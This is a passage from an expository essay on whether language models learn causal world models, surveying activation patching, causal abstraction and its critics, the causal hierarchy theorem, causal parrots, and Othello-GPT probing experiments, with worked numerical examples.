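Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert otherwise. In their experiments, models' vectors mirrored a grid about equally well whether the random walk on that grid appeared in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. But the models reliably predicted valid next words only when the walk was in their own reply.

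Testing whether a network uses the structure it has learned requires intervening on the network, most directly by setting an internal value by hand. In an example from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a small network that works with true and false values outputs −1.2, which means false. Changing one hidden unit from −0.34 to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which means true. This shows that the unit affects the output, but it doesn't alone show what the unit represents.

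### Patching a network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains a more informative method with a network that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The network's answers can't show whether it adds x and y first and then z, as a person might, because adding y and z first gives the same totals. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes the same problem for a network that tells cats from dogs. Its behaviour may fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well.

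With numbers filled in, the test runs as follows:

1. Write the suspected algorithm as a causal model. Here S = x + y, and the output is S + z.
2. Pick a part of the network, L, that might hold S.
3. Run the network on a source input, (5, 4, 4), and save the activations in L. The output is 13.
4. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the normal output is 6. This time overwrite L with the saved activations and let the later layers finish the calculation.
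5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. S comes from the source and is 9, z comes from the base and is 3, and the output is 12.
6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many other pairs of inputs.

The swap in steps 3 and 4 is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention. Causal abstraction adds the matching swap in the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm give the same output for every such pair of swaps, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the states that real inputs produce. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps for which the outputs agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

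These inputs give a different output for each hypothesis about L:

| What L contributes to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| y + z | 9 |
| x + z | 11 |
| x + y | 12 |
| x + y + z | 13 |

An output of 12 still leaves one ambiguity, because L might hold x and y separately for a later layer to add. Researchers can test this by patching smaller pieces of L. If one piece holds x alone, swapping it gives 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for GPT-2 small, an early language model, adding three numbers from 1 to 10. The candidates are one state in which nothing has been summed, three in which one pair has been summed, and one that holds the full total.

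Patching can also show whether x affects the output without going through L. Raising x from 1 to 5 raises the output from 6 to 10. If we keep x at 1 and copy only L from the run with x = 5, the output also rises to 10, so the indirect effect through L is 4. If we raise x to 5 but hold L at its old value, the output stays at 6, so the direct effect is 0 and all of x's influence passes through L. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this measurement, called mediation analysis, as a special case of comparing a network with a causal model.

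The part that holds x + y need not be a set of whole neurons. Suppose the network has two neurons with these values:

n₁ = 0.8(x + y) + 0.6z

n₂ = 0.6(x + y) − 0.8z

The next layer computes 1.4n₁ − 0.2n₂, which equals x + y + z. Swapping n₁ alone gives 13.56 and swapping n₂ alone gives 5.44, so neither neuron matches the algorithm. But 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ equals x + y. If we rotate the axes so that one of them measures x + y, and swap only along that axis, the output is 12, which matches the algorithm. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation to make such swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, where the relation within each pair was either "same" or "different". Researchers found no set of neurons that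 matched the obvious algorithm, but they did find a match after a rotation.

To test a claim about the world, researchers replace the sum with a causal model of the street, in which wetting the pavement makes it slippery but does not make it rain. They might take the vectors that seem to encode wet pavement from the language model's run on a story about a wet street and patch them into its run on a story about a dry one. If the patch changes the language model's predictions about slipping but not about rain, that is evidence that it represents the causal direction correctly.

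The test needs care because a patch intervenes on the network, not on the street. If the patch works like news that the pavement is wet, the model's estimate of the chance of rain should rise. A model may also compute rain from wetness when a story mentions only the puddles, since the order of computations in a network need not follow the order from cause to effect. The result bears on causal direction only if the story makes clear that somebody wetted the pavement, for instance with a hose.

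### Newman's objection

Each of these tests looks for a mapping under which the model resembles the world. The mere existence of a mapping can tell us little, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know the physical world only by its structure. Newman answered that if there are enough objects, a relation with any chosen structure always exists among them. Knowing only that such a relation exists therefore tells us only how many objects there are.

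Any four things can be made isomorphic to the street if we can define the relation between them however we like. For example, we can pair a spoon, a key, a coin and a cork with Rain, Sprinkler, Wet and Slippery, and say that one object "zaps" another whenever an arrow runs from the first one's partner to the second's. The spoon and the key then zap the coin, and the coin zaps the cork. We can do the same with any four vectors in any language model, trained or untrained. We can't do it if we have to choose the relation before looking at the street and the relation has to be one that matters inside the system, such as "changing this changes that".

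Philosophers had a similar argument about computers. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system runs almost any program. As Geiger and colleagues recount, David Chalmers replied that to run a program, a system's parts must have the same causal relations as the program's parts, including in situations that never arise. Interchange interventions seem to test for these relations, so one might expect causal abstraction to escape Newman's objection.

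It escapes only if there are limits on the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with completely flexible mappings, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
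- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose it adds y and z first. Its internal state still determines the whole input, so a flexible enough mapping can compute x + y from that state and label the result "S". When we swap S, the mapping must convert the new value back into a network state. Some state leads to an output of 12, and the mapping can produce that one, so the test succeeds even though the network itself never computes x + y.

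Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm first registers the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear mapping, language models with random parameters matched the algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task. With linear mappings, only a fully trained model came close. In another task, which compared pairs of vectors, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% agreement with every kind of mapping, even the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping network that was too small.

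Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They say the network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives perfect control over the network in principle. But people usually want an explanation that predicts what a system will do in new cases, which requires restricting the mapping to structures native to the way the system works. If a child who practised with shapes and faces has learned to judge sameness in general, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A mapping tailored to the practice items does not support that prediction. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear mappings helped to predict models' behaviour on altered versions of a task.

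One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The flexible mapping worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from its training sentences.

Nobody has a principled rule for which mappings to allow. The theorem doesn't apply if mappings must be linear, but that restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, and some small networks demonstrably don't. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such exception in a pretrained large language model, so the assumption is reasonable there, though unproven. A high matching score is much stronger evidence if the same kind of mapping fails on an untrained copy of the network and the mapping fitted to the trained network still works on new words.

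### Whether the match explains success

A restricted mapping may still pick out the wrong structure in the world. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a correspondence makes something a representation only if the system exploits the correspondence and doing so explains the system's success.

For a match to count, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations that mirror the world. The relative colours of a person's neurons might happen to mirror something in the world, but the brain doesn't respond to those colours. Patching can test for this sensitivity if it changes the relations between vectors, not just single vectors.

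A system's success must also depend on how well its internal structure matches the external one. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's neural activity happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

When a language model trained only on text matches the world, it may be relying on a match with the text instead. For example, if its vectors for colour words mirror the colours, the model may be relying on a match with how people use the words, and the match with the colours may be a side effect. Such a model's inputs and outputs are all text, so it is not obvious that it performs any task at which a match with the world could help it succeed.

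Whether a model's output counts as a success depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone knew. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, though it would correctly predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which standard applies. Pretraining rewards probable continuations, so "Warsaw" would still be a success. Further training on human ratings rewards answers partly for being true, which gives the model tasks that concern the world.

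He concludes that training on text does not, in principle, prevent a model from learning a structure that matches the world. A model whose only task is to predict words might use such a structure to do so, for instance by working out the true capital and then adjusting for a writer who is bad at geography. To test whether a model does this, he proposes varying its match with the world separately from its match with patterns in the text. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so a researcher could shift a model's vectors towards the real pairs of countries and capitals or towards the common pairs of words, and see which shift improves its predictions more.

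Existing work only partly tests whether a model matches the world. In a study discussed by Williams, Chen and colleagues moved models' vectors for cities away from the correct coordinates and found that the models got worse at naming the country each city is in. The study did not repeat the experiment with word statistics, and it scored the models on whether their answers were true, although they had been trained only to predict text.

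A structure can represent the world without leading to success. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of somebody who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round. They will reliably get lost, yet they still have a map. His definition therefore requires only that the information support robust behaviour, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Tests still need to compare world with text, since a model could behave just as robustly by tracking either.

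The tests bear on the four strengths of the claim as follows, with a restricted mapping assumed throughout:

| Test | Which things go together | Relations among things | Causal direction | Use in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy, similarity analysis, rotation | Yes | Only as closeness | No | No |
| Probe with a control task | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ordered pairs and new variables | No |
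| Activation patching alone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Causal abstraction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the story specifies an intervention | Yes |
| Williams's comparison of world and text | Takes from other tests | Takes from other tests | Takes from other tests | Yes, and whether the match used is with the world |

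## What text can reveal about causes: the arguments

The tests in the last section examine trained models. What they can find depends partly on how much causal structure the training text contains, and most of the argument about that doesn't require looking inside a model.

### Text as an effect of the world

When someone sees a glass break and writes about it, the breakage is one of the causes of the sentence, so the sentence carries information about the breakage. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the world leaves an "imprint" on language in this way, affecting word order and grammar as well as vocabulary. People usually narrate events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". They often put a condition or a cause in a subordinate clause, as in "If you study hard, you will pass the exam".

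Training rewards a model for recovering what produces such patterns. A program that gives the next word a probability p can store that word in about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, recalls an argument by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that searching for the best compression drives a model to discover the hidden laws that generated the text. Suppose a diary records every day whether it rained, whether the pavement was wet and whether it was slippery. If half the days are rainy and the three always go together, a program that guesses each one separately needs three bits a day, but a program that works out the other two from the rain needs only one bit.

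The writer is also part of the hidden process. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argues that a language model can infer from the start of a document what sort of person probably wrote it, including their beliefs and goals, and so predict the rest. The model then recovers somebody's view of the world. Training rewards the model equally for learning how a plumber thinks about leaks and how a dowser thinks about underground streams, as long as it can tell which of them wrote the text.

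Models trained on text have never felt rain, but they learn from people who have. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, calls this connection "indirect causal grounding", where grounding is whatever connects a word or an internal state with the thing it is about. Lyre imagines a man, Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with unlimited books, newspapers, radio and telephone calls, but no pictures. Like a text-only model, he has contact with the world only through other people's words. Ordinary people also depend on this kind of contact for some things. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can still think and talk about it.

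The uranium example also shows that this kind of grounding guarantees little causal knowledge. Most people who can talk about enriched uranium could not say how it is enriched or what would happen if too much of it were stacked in one place. "Causal" in Lyre's phrase describes the chain that leads from rain through a writer to a model, and a model at the end of that chain need not know what rain causes. Millière and Buckner add that an inherited link may not even be enough for reference, since some theories of representation also require a standard by which the model can be right or wrong about the world.

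Lyre goes further and claims that models do extract causal regularities. But the evidence he cites is mostly from studies in which models' vectors mirrored similarities between colours or the locations of places. Scores for how well the vectors match these patterns are the same regardless of what causes what.

The compression argument has the same gap. A program can infer the rain from the slippery pavement as easily as the reverse, and it saves the same two bits a day either way. It can get this saving by finding that the three go together, without finding which of them causes the others.

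### Two worlds with the same record

Pearl's claim that associations cannot settle questions about new actions has a proof, which can be illustrated with two imaginary worlds, each with one fair coin. In the copying world, X is the coin and Y is a device that shows whatever X shows. In the hidden-coin world, nobody can see the coin, and X and Y both copy it. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

| Question | Copying world | Hidden-coin world |
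|---|---|---|
| How often do X and Y both show 1? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How often do they both show 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| If we see that X is 1, how likely is Y = 1? | 1 | 1 |
| If we set X to 1 by hand, how likely is Y = 1? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both showed 0. Would Y have shown 1 if we had set X to 1? | Yes | No |

The first three rows concern observation, and they are the same across the worlds. Someone who only watched the coins could therefore never learn which world they were in, however long they watched. Training a larger neural network on the same record would not help.

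The causal hierarchy theorem, the result by Bareinboim and colleagues mentioned earlier, shows that this is the normal case. For some structural causal models, the observational probabilities settle every question about interventions, because any other model with the same probabilities gives the same answers. But these exceptions have measure zero, which means that the chance of picking one at random is zero.

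The theorem guarantees only that at least one question stays unanswered, so others may still be answerable. It also applies to a learner who assumes nothing about the causal graph. With the assumptions listed earlier (Markov, faithfulness and no hidden common causes), observation was enough to recover every arrow in the street graph. For the coins, assuming no hidden common causes would rule out the hidden-coin world, but observation still could not distinguish X → Y from Y → X, because the two are Markov equivalent.

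If all text consisted of lines such as "X showed heads and Y showed heads", the theorem would apply directly. A perfect predictor of that text would give the same probabilities in both worlds, so it would have no basis for predicting what happens when somebody turns X over.

### Experiments in the corpus

Besides sightings, real text includes reports of interventions. Somebody in the hidden-coin world might write, "I turned X to heads by hand, and Y showed tails." An honest and careful writer in the copying world would never write this. The theorem still holds, but it applies to worlds that agree on all the observed variables, and these two no longer do, because the corpus now also records whether a person set X or merely saw it. A model that reads the experimenter's report is still only observing, but the probability of that report differs between the two worlds.

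A few such reports can be strong evidence of which world they came from, even if writers are careless. Suppose writers misreport Y in one case out of 20, and Y is tails in five of ten independent reports of setting X to heads. That pattern is about 4,000 times as probable in the hidden-coin world (0.5¹⁰) as in the copying world (0.05⁵ × 0.95⁵).

The calculation assumes that people publish every attempt. If they report only the attempts in which Y follows X, because failures are less interesting, the reports again look the same in both worlds.

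It also assumes that people set the coin without regard to anything else that affects Y. Most actions people write about don't meet this condition. In the example of the dropped glasses, families chose carpet because they had toddlers, so stories about those families would exaggerate the benefit of carpet just as the raw figures did, even though each story describes a real action.

More direct data would not remove this problem, because the people recorded would still do things for reasons. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do over their lifetimes. A model trained to predict those recordings would have far more information about cause and effect than one trained on text, a difference they treat as one of degree.

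### Causal parrots

People also state causes outright in writing. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem. Someone who wants to know how altitude affects temperature can measure both in many places and infer the relation, or look it up on Wikipedia, where the conclusion of such work is already written down.

Their main example starts from a correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate countries eat and how many Nobel laureates they have per head. Wealth probably increases both. In a simplified version, a country is rich with probability one half. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a fair coin lands heads, and has many laureates if a second fair coin lands heads. A poor country eats little chocolate and has few laureates. All the countries that eat a lot of chocolate are therefore rich, so half of them have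 many laureates. But if every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter would have many laureates, the same share as before.

The observed figures for chocolate and laureates do not show whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates. A document that describes the causal graph does, because the graph has no arrow from chocolate to laureates. Zečević and colleagues therefore define a "meta SCM", a causal model whose variables can include facts about another causal model. One of its variables might be the whole graph for chocolate and laureates, written as a table of zeros and ones. Observing that variable in the meta SCM is enough to answer a question about intervention in the original model.

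"Causal Parrots" conjectures that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the right answer appeared in the training data and giving it reduces the training error. On this view, a model is a "causal parrot" that has learned which words go with the words of the question. The paper calls this learned association a correlation of causal facts. It does not prove the conjecture, which would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text and showing that the stated facts were the best available answers. It describes both steps as close to infeasible.

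A causal parrot may still have causal knowledge. Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning facts from physical measurements amounts to understanding, while learning them from an article does not. But a meteorologist who has never carried a thermometer up a mountain still knows why it is cold at the top, and scientists accept most of what they know about causes on the word of other scientists. By the paper's own definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, regardless of where it got that answer.

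A more useful distinction is between models that store causal claims separately and models that combine them. In a chain of ten variables, each of which causes the next, a writer needs nine sentences to state the links. These imply answers to 45 questions about whether an earlier variable affects a later one. A model that stores each answer separately needs 45 entries, while one that combines the links needs nine. The second model can also revise its answers when it learns that a link is broken. If the link between the fifth and sixth variables is broken, 25 of the 45 answers change. The first model would have to relearn each of those 25 from text, and they may never have been written down.

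One of the paper's own experiments gave models short causal chains and asked what followed. In six of the questions, the things in the chain had invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered all six correctly, while GPT-3 got none right. GPT-4 almost certainly hadn't read these facts before, so reciting facts doesn't explain its success. It may instead have learned a verbal pattern, that "A causes B" and "B causes C" go with "A causes C". These six questions can't distinguish that from a more general ability to reason with a graph, but they suggest that the conjecture is too narrow if it covers only facts in the training data.

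### Learning how to find out

A reader can also learn how to discover causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert. The expert first experimented on variables to find out which affected which, then used the result to reach a goal. The agents took no actions of their own during training, but when they could act at test time, they ran experiments and used causal links that had never occurred in the recordings.

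In the coin example, the recordings might show an expert who turns over one device, watches the others, and only then decides which to set. An imitator that has seen this done with many devices can do the same with a new pair, and so find out which world it is in. It needs no prior knowledge of the new pair, but it must be able to manipulate them. A language model meets this condition if it can run code or operate instruments, but not if it must answer at once from memory.

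Lampinen and colleagues also found that written explanations let agents generalise correctly even from training data in which the possible causes were perfectly confounded, as X and the hidden coin are. Language models trained only to predict the next word could learn an experimental strategy from a few examples in the prompt, if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

These results don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data were not purely observational. The learners were passive, but the expert had intervened. Much of a language model's training text also describes interventions, including laboratory reports, repair manuals and forum posts by people who changed one setting at a time to fix a printer.

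### Words as difference-makers

Pietsch argues that ordinary training could extract causal structure without a graph or an explicit causal claim, through what he calls variational induction. Its main tool is the method of difference, which philosophers of science have discussed for centuries. Suppose someone in an unfamiliar room flips one switch and leaves the others alone. If the ceiling light goes on, that switch makes a difference to the light. If nothing happens, the switch is irrelevant to the light, at least with the others set as they are.

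For a language model, Pietsch treats each earlier word together with its position as a switch, and the next word as the light. He gives four training sentences, each of which states how an English word translates into another language. They differ only in the words below, and the model has to predict the last one:

| "Word" or "token" | English term | Language | Word to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
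| word | dog | German | Hund |
| token | dog | German | Hund |
| word | dog | French | chien |
| word | cat | German | Katze |

Each of the last three sentences differs from the first in one word. Changing "word" to "token" doesn't change the answer, so that word is irrelevant here. Changing "German" to "French" or "dog" to "cat" does change it, so both of those words are difference-makers.

Pietsch argues that training has the same effect as comparing sentences in pairs like this, even though the model does not make such comparisons. The argument is that a model that misses a difference-maker makes larger errors. Suppose a model ignores the target language, and two of its three training sentences about dogs end in "Hund" and one in "chien". Under the standard training objective, the best it can do is match those frequencies by giving "Hund" a probability of two thirds. Its average loss is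 then 0.92 bits per sentence. A model that takes the language into account can bring the loss close to zero, so training adjusts the parameters in that direction.

Even in this small example, a model could have no training error without learning that "word" and "token" are interchangeable, because it could memorise all four sentences separately. It is harder to tell which words matter when several change at once. If the only two sentences were the first one above and one that gives "chat" as the French for the English token "cat", the new answer could be due to any one of the three changes or any combination of them, which makes seven possibilities. Pietsch's remedy is varied data and a preference for simple solutions. He attributes that preference to the network's narrower layers, which force it to compress. He notes that developers usually remove duplicate passages from training data, which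 would make little sense if models learned by repetition alone.

The account explains well how a model can learn which words help predict others, but it does not show that these relations are causal relations in the world. "German" helps predict "Hund" because of a convention, and Pietsch accepts that the method picks up both definitions and causes. Difference-making among words also follows the order of the text, which can mention an effect before its cause. In "There were puddles in the street this morning, so during the night it had", replacing "puddles" with "dust" changes the likely continuation from "rained" to "stayed dry". This makes "puddles" a difference-maker for "rained", although creating puddles does not cause rain.

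Pietsch argues that training guards against spurious relations. In his example, rain always makes a street wet, and people in raincoats accompany wet streets 95% of the time. A model that can use either will learn to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them at all would lead to mistakes. This works if it is clear from every passage whether it rained. When a passage mentions only the raincoats, the best prediction is that the street is wet, so training rewards the model for using raincoats when rain isn't mentioned. A model that learns this will be wrong about a street where an advertising agency has handed out raincoats on a sunny day, unless its training text included something similar.

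On his account, causal structure in text represents relationships in the world if the training corpora are "adequately chosen". The two coins show how demanding this condition is. Suppose a corpus records only what X and Y showed. In both worlds, the word for X is a perfect difference-maker for the word for Y, and the corpus has plenty of positive and negative cases. Yet the inference that X controls Y is correct in only one of the worlds.

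The method of difference itself explains the failure. It requires what Pietsch calls homogeneity, meaning that everything else that might matter stays the same between the cases being compared. The hidden-coin world violates this condition, because whenever X differs between two records, so does the hidden coin. But when Pietsch applies the condition to language models, he asks only that the training sequences be long enough to determine the next word, at least probabilistically. The coin corpus meets that requirement perfectly, since X determines the next word, so homogeneity among words is a weaker condition than homogeneity among the things they describe.

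An adequate corpus would have to include cases in which one possible cause occurs without the others, and report them whether or not they turned out as expected. In practice that means records of interventions, natural accidents that work like interventions, or true statements about mechanisms. Pietsch says that we can judge only in hindsight whether the data were sufficient, by checking whether the model answers correctly. But a model can correctly answer questions about what usually occurs together even if its corpus would lead it to wrong answers about the effects of actions. The check therefore has to include questions about interventions whose answers we know from another source.

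Variety can help reveal causal direction in another way, which partly repairs the argument from compression. Suppose two towns have the same kind of pavement, but it rains on 50% of days in one and 10% in the other. In both, the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days.

| | Rainy town | Dry town |
|---|---|---|
| Days with rain | 50% | 10% |
| Rainy days with wet pavement | 90% | 90% |
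| Rainless days with wet pavement | 10% | 10% |
| Days with wet pavement | 50% | 18% |
| Wet-pavement days on which it rained | 90% | 50% |
| Dry-pavement days on which it rained | 10% | 1% |

The first three rows and the last three rows each describe a town completely. The first three go from cause to effect, and only one of their numbers changes between towns. The last three go from effect to cause, and all three numbers change. A program compressing reports from hundreds of towns would therefore save space by describing rain first and then pavement. This saving depends on the mechanism staying the same while its causes vary, and a network with billions of parameters may not need the shorter description. But the example shows that data from changing circumstances can contain information about causal direction even when nobody intervenes.

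### What coping with every change would require

Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a reward in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that if the agent does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem's main assumption is about how well the agent performs rather than what data it learns from.

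A betting game with the coins shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose Y copies X only 80% of the time, and the agent wins a pound if it guesses Y correctly. The organiser announces that she will set Y to 0 with probability q, and otherwise set X to 1 and leave Y alone. Y then shows 1 with probability (1 − q) × 0.8. An agent that always makes the best guess will switch from 1 to 0 when this probability falls below one half, at q = 0.375. An onlooker who knows nothing about the coins can repeat the game with different values of q, see where the agent switches, and calculate that setting X to 1 makes Y show 1 with probability 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.375), or 0.8. In the hidden-coin world, the agent would switch as soon as q rose above zero, and the same calculation would give 0.5.

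The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine which decision is best. Here, guessing does not move the coins.
- No single decision is best under every change.
- The agent adapts to each of a large family of changes, made up of interventions on individual variables and lotteries over such interventions, and always does nearly as well as possible.

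Given these, an observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the reward, in all but a negligible set of environments. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if it is slightly suboptimal.

Predicting text well is not enough for the theorem to apply to a language model. Training rewards average accuracy on one fixed collection of documents and guarantees nothing about changes that the collection does not cover. If we treat each prediction as a decision and its score as the reward, the first assumption holds, because a prediction does not alter the document. But the third assumption would then cover the model's behaviour under every relevant intervention on the things the text describes, and no finite set of test questions can fully establish that it holds.

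The theorem also does not offer a way around the causal hierarchy. A model that had read only observations of X and Y could not make the best guess in both worlds after somebody set X, so it would not be robust in the required sense. The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but not where it could have learned it or how it stores it. The onlooker recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions, without needing to find anything inside the agent that looks like a graph.

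### What predicting the next token identifies

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result that does concern text predictors. They suppose that hidden concepts generate text. Each concept takes one of a limited number of values, such as "raining" or "not raining", and the concepts may cause one another in any pattern without loops. A model sees a context x and predicts the next token. The theorem relates the vector f(x) that the model computes from the context to the probabilities of the hidden concepts:

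f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x), for every combination c of concept values] + b

Here A is a fixed table of numbers and b is a fixed vector. Suppose the only concepts are Rain and Wet, which gives four combinations. After "There were puddles outside the door", rain with a wet pavement might have a probability of 70%, a wet pavement without rain 28%, and the other two combinations 1% each. The model's vector is then approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of these four probabilities, with weights from A, plus b. This would help explain why changing one concept, such as the sex of a ruler, often shifts a model's vectors in a consistent direction.

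The result rests on several assumptions:

- Once the concepts are fixed, the context provides no further information about the next token.
- The model has enough data and capacity, and training succeeds well enough that its predictions match the true probabilities.
- The vectors that the model uses to score different tokens are varied enough to span its whole vector space.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. Two further conditions limit how much the probabilities of the concepts may depend on a single token.

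The first assumption is hard to satisfy because the next word also depends on the exact wording so far. It can hold only if "concepts" include things like being halfway through a stock phrase. The last assumption is doubtful for everyday knowledge, which writers tend to leave out. Liu and colleagues note that a writer's intent or tone may not show in the text, and their result becomes less exact as more concepts stay hidden.

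The vector may also mix the concepts together. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, while a model's vector has at most tens of thousands of numbers, so in general nobody can recover the probability of every combination from the vector. Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on 27 sets of word pairs that differ in a single concept. In several families of language models, each concept shifted the vectors in a direction that lined up well with a classifier trained to detect that concept, and much less with the classifiers for the others.

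Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not imply that a model recovers the arrows between concepts. If the two concepts are what X shows and what Y shows, each combination of values has the same probability in the copying world as in the hidden-coin world. If people describe what they see in the same way in both worlds, every context also supports the same conclusions about X and Y in both, so vectors that satisfy the equation in one world satisfy it equally well in the other. In simulations, Liu and colleagues generated concepts from random causal graphs and found that simple classifiers could recover the concepts' values across graphs of different density. They did not try to recover the graphs.

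If people write about how the coins work, however, whether Y copies X is itself a hidden concept that shapes the text, and the theorem covers it like any other. After a context that describes how the coins work, an ideal predictor's vector would depend on the probability that Y copies X. The predictor would then represent the kind of causal fact that Zečević and colleagues have in mind, in the same way as anything else the text is about. It is an empirical question whether the model would also use that fact to work out what Y shows after somebody turns X over. Researchers can study this most cleanly when they build the world and write the text themselves.

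## Models trained from scratch on worlds with known rules

Nobody has a complete causal graph of the events behind ordinary text, so researchers can't measure exactly how closely a language model matches it. They can avoid this problem by inventing a small world with rules they write themselves. They record what happens in it as strings of tokens and train a transformer with random initial parameters to predict the next token. They know the right answer to every question about that world, including what each intervention would do. The model has also seen no other text, so it can't succeed by reciting something it learned elsewhere.

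However, such worlds are small and closed, and the strings usually describe them completely. The record of a board game lists every move, and nothing else affects the board, whereas writers of ordinary text leave out most of what affects the events they describe. Williams asked of capital cities whether a model matches the world or only the text. That question makes little sense for a game, because the list of moves determines the board exactly. Success in such a world shows that next-token training can produce a world model, which some sceptics had denied, but not that training on ordinary text does.

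### The board behind the moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, Black can open on C5, which traps White's disc on D5 against Black's disc on E5 and turns it black. The causal graph is roughly this:

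Moves so far → Board → Legal next moves

Othello-GPT was trained only on strings of moves. Each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where players can place a disc. The four central squares have no token because they are occupied from the start. The training data did not specify that C5 is next to D5, or even that there is a board.

Li and colleagues trained this eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its first choice of next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. The same architecture trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal choices 5.17% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that open on C5, a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

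Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than linear probes on an untrained model. Probes with a small neural network were wrong on 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with 26.2% on an untrained model.

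In the most important step, Li and colleagues took a partial game and adjusted the model's vectors until the probe gave a different colour for one square. Later layers partly restored the original colour, so the researchers repeated the adjustment in each remaining layer. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted as errors the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. On 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a legal game, the model averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustments. On 1,000 boards that could not occur in a legal game, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

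Such an edit works like an intervention on the colour of a disc. After the edits, the model's predictions changed as the rules require, even on impossible boards. This is good evidence that the model had learned the second arrow in the graph as a general mechanism rather than a list of familiar positions. It is weaker evidence about the first arrow, because the edits bypass the model's way of working out the board from the moves.

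### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes' failure depended on how the discs were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with those labels, compared with only about 75% with "black" and "white".

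A linear probe can fail to recover a disc's colour even when the colour is easy to work out from the vector. For example, a vector might store +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and separately store +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of these two numbers gives the right colour in all four cases.

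A researcher who had tried only linear probes with black and white labels might have concluded that the model did not represent the board. Nanda and colleagues infer that the features a model uses may not be the ones that seem natural to a person. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also made the edits simpler. Adding one vector at each layer to turn "yours" into "mine" left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

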